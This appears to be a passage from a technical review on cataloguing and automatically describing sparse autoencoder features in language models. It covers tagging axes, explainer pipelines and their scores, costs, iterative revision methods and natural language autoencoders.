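| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | part of speech predicts activation |
| PCA | the direction along which activations vary most | cosine similarity with that direction |

These classes cover less than half of the dense features. They also use different criteria, since "position" describes a feature's input, "alphabet" its output and "PCA" its geometry.

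### Local and long-range features

Some features are active for one token and others for a whole passage. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a dictionary in which training sets a persistence value for each feature. The example features from the most persistent 1% are active on passages with a coherent subject, while those from the least persistent half respond to local strings, syntax and templates. These are selected examples with good descriptions, so we can't judge from them how consistent the pattern is. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar division between a group of high-level features, which reflect subject and context, and a group of low-level ones, which reflect syntax.

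This axis is separate from the previous distinction between words and concepts because some dense features don't fit that distinction. A position feature can depend on a full stop many tokens back without representing any concept. Context-binding features stay active over long stretches, but their subject changes from text to text. Features 7541 and 2009 at layer 12, which form an opposite pair, seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered these features, a judge model rated 4.3% of the results unclear if it had seen examples from the same text, and 71.1% if the examples came from other texts.

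"Long-range" can also mean two things, that a feature stays active over many tokens or that it depends on distant text. A feature that marks the closing bracket of a long aside is active on one token but depends on an opening bracket far back, so persistence values would miss the dependence. A cataloguer could check for it by deleting the earlier text and seeing whether the feature is still active.

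### Classifying features from the weights

Most of these tags require running the model on a lot of text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, classify features from the weights alone, and run the model only to check the result. For each feature, they give every token in the vocabulary two scores:

input score = encoder direction · token's embedding

output score = normalised decoder direction · token's unembedding

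A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model, and its unembedding is the list the model uses to score it as a possible next token. A high input score suggests that the token activates the feature, and a high output score suggests that the feature promotes the token.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, those tokens have similar embeddings, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. They set each cut-off for the output scores at the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and apply the same cut-offs everywhere. On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B pass all three tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20.8% pass on output scores and 8.9% on input scores.

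These proportions depend heavily on the cut-offs. With the looser 25th-percentile cut-offs, 50.4% of Gemma-2-2B's features count as semantic, and with the stricter 75th-percentile ones only 9.9% do. The scores have no natural gap, so the finding that a quarter of features are semantic results mostly from choosing the median. The pattern across layers is more robust. Gemma has more semantic features in its early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama, which uses separate embeddings and unembeddings, the early layers have features tied to input tokens and the late layers have features tied to output tokens.

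A judge model given only each feature's top five tokens closely matched the classification, with a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Liu and Deng only gave it features that passed all three tests or failed all three, which leaves out the borderline cases. They also ablated semantic features and comparable non-semantic features. In 88% to 100% of pairs, ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating the non-semantic one did. This confirms that the weights predict a real effect, although the non-semantic feature had no particular reason to affect that token.

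"Semantic" has a narrow meaning here. The top tokens in one of Liu and Deng's examples are mostly forms of "your", and *Beyond Token Scale* might well class that example as a surface rule. A catalogue tag should therefore name the test used to assign it.

The weights also suggest a possible function for some features that have no clear token meaning. Liu and Deng calculate how a feature would affect attention in the next layer, where a token's "query" affects which tokens it attends to and its "key" affects which tokens attend to it. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one attention head, more than 95% of its simulated attention goes to its ten main targets. It is a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention. Ablating these features changed the relevant attention more than ablating comparable ones did, by a median factor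 of at least 43 for query specialists and at least 9 for key hubs. Features without a clear token meaning generally had a larger role in attention than those with one, but the two groups overlapped, and the relationship reversed in Llama's early layers.

### One feature on every axis

Feature 15287 is one of the alphabet features that Sun and colleagues found at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. The tokens it affects most include "R", "RI", "rb" and "getR".

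| Axis | Tag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input or output | output | 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R |
| Word or concept | word, on the output side | the tokens share a letter but no topic |
| Frequency | dense | active on 16% of tokens |
| Local or long-range | not assessed | needs activation examples or a deletion test |
| Semantic by weights | borderline | the tokens' spellings are only moderately similar |
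| Role in attention | not applicable | layer 25 is the last, so no attention layer follows |

The borderline tag comes from applying Liu and Deng's spelling formula to the eight tokens that Sun and colleagues list. The average similarity is about 0.30 if capitals and leading spaces count as distinct characters. Liu and Deng's published examples of semantic features, from the larger Gemma model, score as low as 0.29. The formula compares whole tokens, so a rule as simple as "starts with R" barely affects the score.

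Sun and colleagues' list includes both features that promote a letter and features that suppress one, so a cataloguer has to check which this feature does to R before naming it "say R".

### A tree or a set of tags

One way to store these results is in a fixed tree, where every feature has a single place. A tree is easy to browse, and the percentages of features in its categories add up to 100, as with a layer of InceptionV1. But somebody has to decide which axis comes first. Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet features at layer 25, of which only 21 were dense. Dividing by frequency first separates those 21 from the other 93, which have the same kind of effect, while dividing by effect first scatters the dense features across different branches.

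Independent tags avoid this choice. A user can search for "output", for "dense" or for both, and an entry can lack one tag and still have others. A cataloguer can also correct one tag without moving the feature. This flexibility matters more for attribution graphs, where a feature's role can vary with the prompt.

Tags also suit features that overlap in meaning. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines four features that are active on the word "growing". Two capture the "-ing" form of "grow", and all four together capture the word's role in the text. The example was deliberately simple, with few active features. In a tree with one place for "growing", a cataloguer would have to choose among the four or split them up, while a shared tag can connect them. Researchers at Anthropic also found some evidence that several features jointly represent a broad topic.

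Tags become inconsistent if everyone invents their own, so a catalogue needs a short list of permitted values, with a test and a cut-off for each. Where possible, it should store measurements as well as tags, so that a feature active on 9.9% of tokens doesn't look entirely different from one active on 10.1%. Anyone who prefers a tree can then generate one from the tags.

### Cells, organs and species

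Biologists classify species in a tree, and Olah has long compared interpretability to biology. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes circuits research as the cellular biology of deep learning, but calls the essay's ideas extremely speculative. Studying cells is worthwhile because different species have similar ones, and a catalogue of one model's features would likewise be more useful if other models had similar features. Olah expects that they do, at least to some extent.

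Another comparison is with anatomy, where tracing small veins doesn't reveal that there is a heart. Olah's candidate for an organ-like structure comes from vision models whose layers are split into branches, with similar neurons gathering in the same branch. He notes that this pattern breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) used SAEs to study features instead of neurons, and found specialised branches in later layers too. This is a reason for a catalogue to allow entries for groups of features. Finding comparable structures in language models is still mostly a hope.

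The comparison also supports classifying features before anyone has a theory of them, since naturalists classified species long before they knew about evolution. But the species tree reflects common descent. Features in a dictionary have no known equivalent of common descent, so nothing makes one order of branching correct. Olah's own example of a family in language models is neurons for "token X in language Y", which form a grid of tokens by languages.

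A grid is closer to the periodic table, which Olah also mentions as something researchers might build if features were the same across models. An element's place in that table follows from its number of protons, which a chemist can measure without knowing the table. Researchers have found no such number for features. Cells and atoms also exist independently of the instrument used to look at them, whereas a different random seed can give a cataloguer different features to classify.

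## Writing descriptions from activation examples

Tags narrow a search, but each entry also needs a sentence stating what the feature responds to. Researchers usually get one by collecting texts that activate the feature, marking the tokens where it is active, and asking a language model, called the explainer, what those tokens have in common.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared many of the choices involved, mostly on a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. They gave each description to a second model, the scorer, and measured how well it could predict the feature's activity. In the detection test, the scorer picks out the texts that activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the marks in a text are on the right tokens. Guessing gives about 0.5 on either test. The median scores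 were:

| Step | Choice | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | equal numbers from each strength band | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Number of examples | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Activation strengths | shown | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | left out | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Written reasoning before the answer | yes | 0.76 | 0.73 |
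| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | a person | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baseline | random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These differences are much smaller than the variation between features. Under the standard settings, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from roughly 0.65 to 0.86, so a cataloguer who tunes every setting will still have many poor descriptions.

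### From text to examples

The first step is to run text through the model and its dictionary. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. The choice of text mainly determines which features can get a description. On this text, 15% of the features never activated, and 30% activated at most 200 times. On the Pile, a collection closer to the dictionary's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. Lengthening the passages to 1,024 tokens also helped, leaving only 5% of features inactive. The features that activated got about equally good descriptions from either collection.

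The next step is to store the activations. A full table for 10 million tokens and 131,000 features would have 1.3 trillion cells, but fewer than 60 features are active on an average token, so storing only the non-zero values takes at most 600 million records per layer. These records are worth keeping because they let anyone draw new examples for a new description later without running the model again.

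The choice of examples shown to the explainer can change a description completely. When given only the strongest examples for feature 209 at layer 8, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, meaning something that separates or protects. Weaker examples also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a description based on the whole range of strengths covered them. The broader description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

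Feature 293 at layer 32 shows the opposite. Its strongest examples produced a description about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from its whole activation range produced a vague description of tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54.

Sampling from the whole range gives slightly better results on average, though a third test, of how similar a description is to the texts, slightly favoured the strongest examples. Since each sampling method fails on different features, a cataloguer could have the explainer write one description from each sample and keep the better one. The test used to choose between them would also need to include weak activations, because the "buffer" description would look fine if tested only on the strongest texts.

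Paulo and colleagues cut each example to 32 tokens, and the active tokens could appear anywhere in it. Moderate changes to this length had little effect on the scores. But a 32-token example can't show the explainer that a feature depends on an opening bracket 200 tokens earlier. The researchers left such long-range features for future work.

### From examples to a description

Earlier methods gave the explainer a list of tokens, one per line, each with its activation. The research group EleutherAI, which published an earlier version of this pipeline in July 2024, kept the text readable and put double angle brackets around the active tokens. For features that are active on much of a text, it could mark only the tokens above some fraction of the strongest activation. Paulo and colleagues used the same marks and added the strength of each active token after the text. Their prompt looks like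 this in outline:

A feature's description should briefly state what the marked words and their texts have in common. It should give a single explanation, not a list of alternatives, and should not mention the marks.

In one worked example, the first text is "and he was <<over the moon>> to find", with activation strengths of 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". Two more texts follow in the same format. The description for all three is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

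THE FEATURE TO DESCRIBE
40 texts in the same format
```

One feature was active in texts such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". This description is broader than the examples, which all involve going back. The word "often" makes it hard to refute, since movement in any direction would fit.

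The explainer can also be given the tokens that the feature promotes. EleutherAI found that adding them brought no significant gain in average scores, and attributed this to explainers focusing on irrelevant details and writing vaguer descriptions. But the scores only measure how well a description predicts when the feature is active, so describing its output correctly does little to raise them. In one Pythia model, feature 12420 at layer 4 was active on assorted function words and punctuation, but its promoted tokens included "she", "her" and "herself". The explainer revised its description when given these tokens.

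Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. For output features like this, they tried leaving out the activation pattern. They steered the feature on ten prompts and showed the explainer the next tokens whose probability rose most. In a worked example, steering on the prompt "Given 4x is less than 10," makes "4", "10" and "40" more likely, and the description is "numbers".

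Asking the explainer to reason in writing before it answered slowed the process and didn't raise the scores. A bigger explainer helped up to a point. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than the 8B version, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no higher than Llama 70B, using prompts that the researchers had tuned for Llama. Descriptions written by people scored no higher either. This could mean that language models already describe features as well as people do, or that the two tests can't detect a better description. Some evidence supports the second reading, because people's descriptions scored higher on a harder test in which the scorer predicts each token's activation (0.36, against about 0.30 for both large models).

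The last step is to store the description along with the explainer's name, the prompt version, the text collection, the sampling rule and the scores. Without these, nobody can tell why feature 12541 has one description about Russian words and another about scientific research. Ordinary readers also need the scores, because a description that scores well and one that scores poorly can sound equally confident. In one randomly chosen sentence, Paulo and colleagues found an active feature described as feminine pronouns and nouns, with detection and fuzzing scores of 0.95 and 0.88. Another active feature in the same sentence was described as proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which covers nearly every noun, and scored 0.68 and 0.56.

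### The cost of a whole dictionary

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring. At that month's prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describing a million features cost $3,400. Scoring them cost $96,000 with the older test, in which the scorer predicts every token's activation, and $2,540 with either the detection or the fuzzing test.

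*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports a newer figure of about $0.0235 per feature, with GPT-5.2 writing the descriptions and the smaller GPT-5 mini evaluating them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, measured the cost of a system that tests and rewrites each description over four rounds. The table applies all these prices to the same 1.5 million features.

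| Method | Prices from | Per feature | 1.5 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description, unscored, GPT-4o mini (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | 2026 | $0.0002 | $300 |
| Description and scoring, Llama 3.1 (EleutherAI) | 2024 | $0.0009 | $1,300 |
| Description and scoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (EleutherAI) | 2024 | $0.0057 | $8,500 |
| Four rounds of revision, GPT-4o mini (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | 2026 | $0.0061 | $9,150 |
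| Description and evaluation, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini (*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*) | 2026 | $0.0235 | $35,250 |
| Four rounds of revision, GPT-5.4, projected (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | 2026 | $0.124 | $186,000 |
| Methods before the 2024 pipeline (EleutherAI) | 2024 | $0.13 | $200,000 |

The 2024 rows are too old to budget from. Token prices for a given model quality have changed since then, and researchers have spent part of any saving on stronger models and longer procedures. Using a strong explainer and several rounds of revision brings the cost back near the level that the 2024 pipeline was meant to avoid.

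The GPT-5.4 projection may also be too low. The same calculation gives $0.0019 per feature for GPT-4o mini, less than a third of the cost that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured. If the actual cost of GPT-5.4 exceeded the projection by the same factor, describing the dictionary would cost about $610,000. Time could also be a constraint, because their system took 176 seconds per feature. At that rate, 1.5 million features would take more than eight years in sequence, or about a month with 100 running at once.

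Writing descriptions is cheap compared with scoring them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing costs $200 per million features, though this may be too low. Their scoring estimates imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens. At that price, showing the model forty examples of 32 tokens for each feature would cost $435 per million features, before counting any instructions. Detection on 100 texts per feature costs about $5,900 per million features at the same prices, more than ten times the $435. Scoring may be getting cheaper. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) projects $931 per 100,000 features for its own version of the older test. Paulo and colleagues had estimated $3,600 for the cheaper of two existing versions, in which the scorer predicts all the activations in a text at once.

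### Choosing which features to describe

Neuronpedia has roughly 50 million searchable features. Describing that many at $0.0235 each would cost about $1.2 million, so anyone building a catalogue of that size has to choose which features are worth paying to describe.

Some features can be described without an explainer. EleutherAI used a program to find features that respond to one of a few tokens regardless of context. It selects features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then puts each of those tokens among 19 random ones and checks whether the feature is still active. If the feature is almost always active, a program can write its description by listing the tokens. In GPT-2's early layers, a substantial share of features passed this test. A similar filter finds features that respond to a token's position in the text, but these made up less than 0.1%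 of the features in any layer.

Another option is to describe features on demand. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, labels only a few features that help readers interpret its results. It treats the labels as "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names, and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. This approach takes almost no work, but it helps only people who have already found a feature, because nobody can search by meaning for a feature that has no description.

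Researchers who want to explain a particular output can rank features by their causal influence on it. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, an average prompt produced 4,188 feature activations in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B, counting a feature again at each token where it was active. Describing each activation separately would cost about $98 and $122 per prompt, respectively. The method estimates each one's contribution to the output and describes at most the top 100, for $2.35. Features that recur across prompts need only one description, so the cost per prompt falls as the catalogue grows. However, the catalogue will reflect the prompts that people happened to study, so it may omit features that matter only in rare, dangerous situations.

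The ranking can also be based on the model's mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that lists how often each feature is active and how often the model errs on the texts that activate it. Someone debugging a classifier can start with features that are both common and associated with errors.

A cataloguer who only wants to know how good the descriptions are can test a random sample. If a share p of n sampled descriptions pass some test, the 95% margin of error is about

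1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a sample of 400 features and a pass rate of 70%, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points. This margin is practically the same for a dictionary of 100,000 features as for one of 10 million. At $0.0235 per feature, the sample costs $9.40. It's better to sample common and rare features separately, since the rare ones are less stable across training runs and may have worse descriptions. A sample estimates the overall error rate, but it can't identify the bad entries outside the sample.

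*DECODE* (2026) tries to locate the bad entries too. Experts assign selected features from a dictionary to one of five diagnostic categories, and an algorithm uses their judgments to predict the categories of the rest. The study used three experts and a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Since most of the diagnoses are predictions, cataloguers should use them to decide what to check next rather than record them as findings.

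All other features can stay without a description. A blank is more useful than a vague description if the entry gives the reason for it. Readers can then tell whether to search more text for examples ("active only 12 times in 10 million tokens") or try another method ("three attempts, none scored above 0.55").

### Revising a description

The standard pipeline runs in a single pass and gives the explainer no feedback on whether its description was wrong. Many descriptions are too broad because the examples don't rule out the broader reading.

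A random text that doesn't activate a feature is usually about something else entirely, so even a poor description excludes it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) therefore selects inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, which a broad description will wrongly include. The paper also splits the description into structured components and refines it iteratively, exploring revisions as branches of a tree. It reports that both changes improved the descriptions and that the similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

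Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, let the system write its own test texts. From the ten strongest examples, GPT-5 first proposes four candidate descriptions. For each, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model being studied, and reads off the activation. It then does one of four things:

- accepts the candidate, if the activation is as strong as predicted
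- rejects it, after repeated failures
- rewrites it, if the result partly matches
- keeps it but tries a different text, if the result contradicts the prediction

When every candidate has been accepted or rejected, or the system runs out of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a final description.

One feature in Qwen3-4B had a single-pass description about English negative contractions ending in "n't". The system tried "won't" and "don't", and the feature stayed at zero, so the final description covers only "can't". For a Gemma-2-2B feature that responds to locks in multithreaded code, the system tried a sentence about turning the lock on a door, and that feature also stayed at zero. Both results make the descriptions more precise in a way that more active examples could not.

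Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's single-pass method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They measured how often new texts written from a description activated the feature, and how well the description predicted activations on existing text. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE raised the first measure from 0.30 to 0.59 and the second from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain is on a task that SAGE already performs in its own loop, so the smaller gain is probably a better guide to how much a reader would benefit. SAGE's descriptions are also longer, with clauses about punctuation, newlines and "occasional spillover". Paulo and colleagues suspect that shorter descriptions are generally more useful, although their scores don't reward brevity.

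Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent keeps rival hypotheses about a feature and ranks them after each round. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that shouldn't, then calculates seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, a judge model's rating, and the statistical separation between the two sets of activations. It orders the hypotheses by their average rank across the seven measures and uses the weakest measures to guide the next revision.

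For one layer-0 feature, the single-pass description was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. It missed the informal French that all the revised descriptions identified. Overall, a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because up to four revised descriptions compete against one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. With Gemini at layer 17, the original came first for 20.5% of features and the four revisions for 24.5%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 20.0%, which is close to an even split. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first more often than any single revision. The revisions may still be better on average, since several similar descriptions don't have four independent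 chances to come first. To find out, someone would have to compare the original with one final revision per feature, on texts that weren't used to produce either.

Researchers can also train a better explainer instead of revising each description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this using feedback from the features' activations. In its human evaluation, three people read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. With its descriptions, they were right for an average of 43.67 of 50 features, compared with 31.67 for a rival method, Activation Oracles, and 25 expected from guessing. The explainer is trained once, and each description then needs only a single pass. This makes the approach attractive for large dictionaries, if the explainer works on features from models it wasn't trained on.

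### Features with several meanings

The standard prompt requires one short description and forbids lists. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, the explainer has to omit one or use a phrase vague enough to cover both. This restriction often causes a low score, which can be mistaken for a sign that the explainer described the feature badly.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that gives a feature several descriptions. For unit 3815 in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL, PRISM produced three: quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. It then scores how well each description matches the unit's activations. It also uses the cosine similarity between the descriptions to score how different they are, so that three rewordings of one idea don't count as three meanings.

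Systems that keep rival hypotheses can detect, as a by-product, that a feature has several meanings. SAGE treats a feature this way when it accepts candidate descriptions that don't overlap. InterpAgent requires at least two distinct hypotheses with good scores, and each must beat the other on at least one of seven measures unless they tie on all of them. It flagged a layer-4 feature for which "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" had nearly equal average ranks.

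A tie can also mean that both descriptions are wrong in different ways, or that a better one would cover both. Adding descriptions can always raise coverage, because a long enough list could describe each example separately. So each meaning in an entry should have its own score, activating examples, and share of the feature's activations. A feature with 95% of its activations on code and 5% on medicine needs different handling from one that splits evenly between the two.

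### Explainers for one domain

A general explainer can also write descriptions too vague to tell units apart when all the examples are about the same subject. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe this problem on Neuronpedia. They were cataloguing a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code, with most of its weights forced to zero to make its circuits easier to trace. Existing explainers produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which are true of every unit in the model. An explainer written for Python produced descriptions such as "for loop and its iterable".

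Lin and colleagues also had to remove or replace some of the text in the examples before running the explainer. Ordinary Python files contain comments, strings and variable names with words the model had never seen in training, and these made the strongest activations uninterpretable. Negative activations also carry meaning in this model, so they ran the explainer separately on positive and negative activations. One neuron's strongest positive activations were on the keyword `for`, and its strongest negative ones were on the built-in function `sorted`. A description based only on the positive examples would have missed the response to `sorted`. They caution that this release hasn't been fully validated.

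An explainer prompted to expect Python is safe to use on a model that has seen only Python. For a general model, a cataloguer would first have to decide which features are about code, perhaps by checking whether most of their activations, weak as well as strong, fall on code. Otherwise, the explainer could describe a feature for any kind of nested brackets as a feature for Python lists.

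## Generating descriptions directly from feature vectors

An explainer that works from examples receives texts that activate a feature, not the feature itself, so it has no examples to work from if the feature was inactive on all the available text. A newer approach gives a language model the feature's vector and prompts the model to describe it. The idea comes from work on describing whole activations.

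### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE rewrites an activation as a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced that list with a few short paragraphs of English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

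1. The original model processes some text, and the researchers record its activation h on one token at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and a rescaled h takes the place of that token's embedding.
3. The verbalizer writes a description of four or five snippets.
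4. The reconstructor reads only this description. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one that produced h, and a learned linear map turns its state on the last token into a guess, ĥ.
5. Training rewards the verbalizer when ‖h − ĥ‖² is small, and adjusts the reconstructor so that it makes a better guess from the same text.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

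1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nothing in this procedure requires the text to be readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers prevented this with a warm start, first training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation, which served as a guess at what a model reading that text would be thinking about. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to the style of the summaries. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them or translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

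The descriptions still include made-up details. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbalizer described a verse that probably ends in "rabbit", which is consistent with what the model wrote next. But it also quoted a request, "Can you fix this poem? I need some rhymes", that appears nowhere in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur on neighbouring tokens.

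### Giving the verbalizer a feature

An activation combines everything the model represents on one token, whereas a catalogue entry describes one feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave an NLA's verbalizer an SAE feature's vector in place of an activation, with no further training. The verbalizer produced "passable explanations for some SAE features", and some of these explanations matched both the feature's strongest examples and its existing description. Lin and Chanin call the experiment very unscientific and don't know why it sometimes works.

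The reconstructor was less useful. When Lin and Chanin gave it existing feature descriptions and compared its output with the features' vectors, the similarity was almost always very low. They suspect the comparison needs adjusting because a single feature's direction doesn't look like a complete activation. For now, a cataloguer who borrows the verbalizer can't rely on the reconstructor to check its descriptions.

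A follow-up post, *SAE it out loud*, tested a verbalizer on features from outside the layer it was trained on. The verbalizer, trained on layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B, gave coherent descriptions of features from layer 40, but the post reports no scores for them. The main experiment used 45 features from layer 20 of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. A linear map, fitted on both models' activations for the same sentences, converted the features' directions for the Gemma verbalizer. The post then compared each description with the one that Qwen's own verbalizer gave for the same feature. The cosine similarity between their text embeddings was 0.16 higher than the average similarity to Qwen's descriptions of the other features. Mixing an average activation into each direction, to make it more like the verbalizer's usual input, raised the difference to 0.21.

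Both descriptions in each pair came from verbalizers, so the result shows that the descriptions agree, not that either is correct. The Gemma verbalizer described a feature labelled "food and recipes" on Neuronpedia as being about mushrooms. Its descriptions of another feature, labelled "food preparation", also mentioned mushrooms, so the mushrooms probably came from the map or the verbalizer.

The outputs also need editing. A typical one describes the format of an article, then a quoted phrase, then the "final token". These details are all invented, because a feature's direction doesn't come from any particular text. A cataloguer would have to extract the common theme from several paragraphs and discard the rest.

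### SAEVerbalizer

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a verbalizer on features from the start. (SAEExplainer injects features into a model in a similar way.) The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the method adds the feature's decoder direction v to the activations h on its last four tokens:

h′ = h + α · n · v/‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the injection. The model then completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens. Training changes only the layers after the injection, so the direction keeps its original meaning where it enters.

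The training data came from Neuronpedia, so Meng and colleagues first checked the quality of its descriptions by inspecting 200 random features from a layer-31 dictionary for Gemma-3-27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate description. That means 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct description, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The sample covers only one dictionary, but it suggests that a verbalizer trained on unfiltered descriptions would learn mostly from bad ones.

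They filtered the pairs in two stages, using a language model as judge:

- In the first stage, the judge saw up to 12 examples. It decided whether each one matched the description, and rated the consistency of the examples and the specificity of the description from 1 to 5. A pair passed with at least 75% matches and two ratings of 3 or more.
- In the second stage, it applied a stricter prompt to up to eight examples. Training pairs needed 87.5% matches and two ratings of at least 4. A "gold" standard, used only for testing, required two ratings of 5.

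They then had the verbalizer describe features it had not seen in training. A judge compared each description with the one on Neuronpedia and counted the two as agreeing if they meant the same thing, if one was a special case of the other, or if they were closely associated. The table shows the percentage of pairs that agreed.

| Model and layer | Training pairs | Training standard | Gold standard | Gold standard, low index |
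|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 24,000 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 24,000 | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | none | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 24,000 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 51.5 |

A feature's index is usually arbitrary, but these dictionaries use Matryoshka training, which prioritizes reconstructing activations from the low-numbered features. Those features are easier to describe, so the 80.5% in the low-index column shouldn't be taken as typical of the dictionary.

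Bigger models and earlier layers did better, and most of the gain came from the first 1,500 pairs. The best verbalizer also worked without retraining on a smaller dictionary for the same layer, where it agreed with 65.9% of gold-standard descriptions. This makes it useful to people who train several dictionaries on one model.

These percentages can't show whether the method is better or worse than describing features from examples, because the descriptions written from examples are used as the correct answers. If a verbalizer corrected a mistake in one of those descriptions, the correction would count against the verbalizer. Meng and colleagues give selected cases that favour the verbalizer. For a feature whose strongest token was always "forever", Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the verbalizer wrote "forever". A fair comparison would test both descriptions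 on new texts.

The test sets also exclude the features that are hardest to describe, since every test feature had passed the filter. All the training pairs had clear descriptions, so the verbalizer was never trained on answers such as "no clear pattern". It gives fluent answers even for reversed directions, which an SAE never produces. For example, it labels one feature "lessons learned" and the reverse of that feature's direction "lesson plan".

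### Identifying without explaining

Anthropic's plain-language introduction, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction only requires the text to identify the activation. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the second part could be true, false or missing without affecting the quality of the reconstruction.

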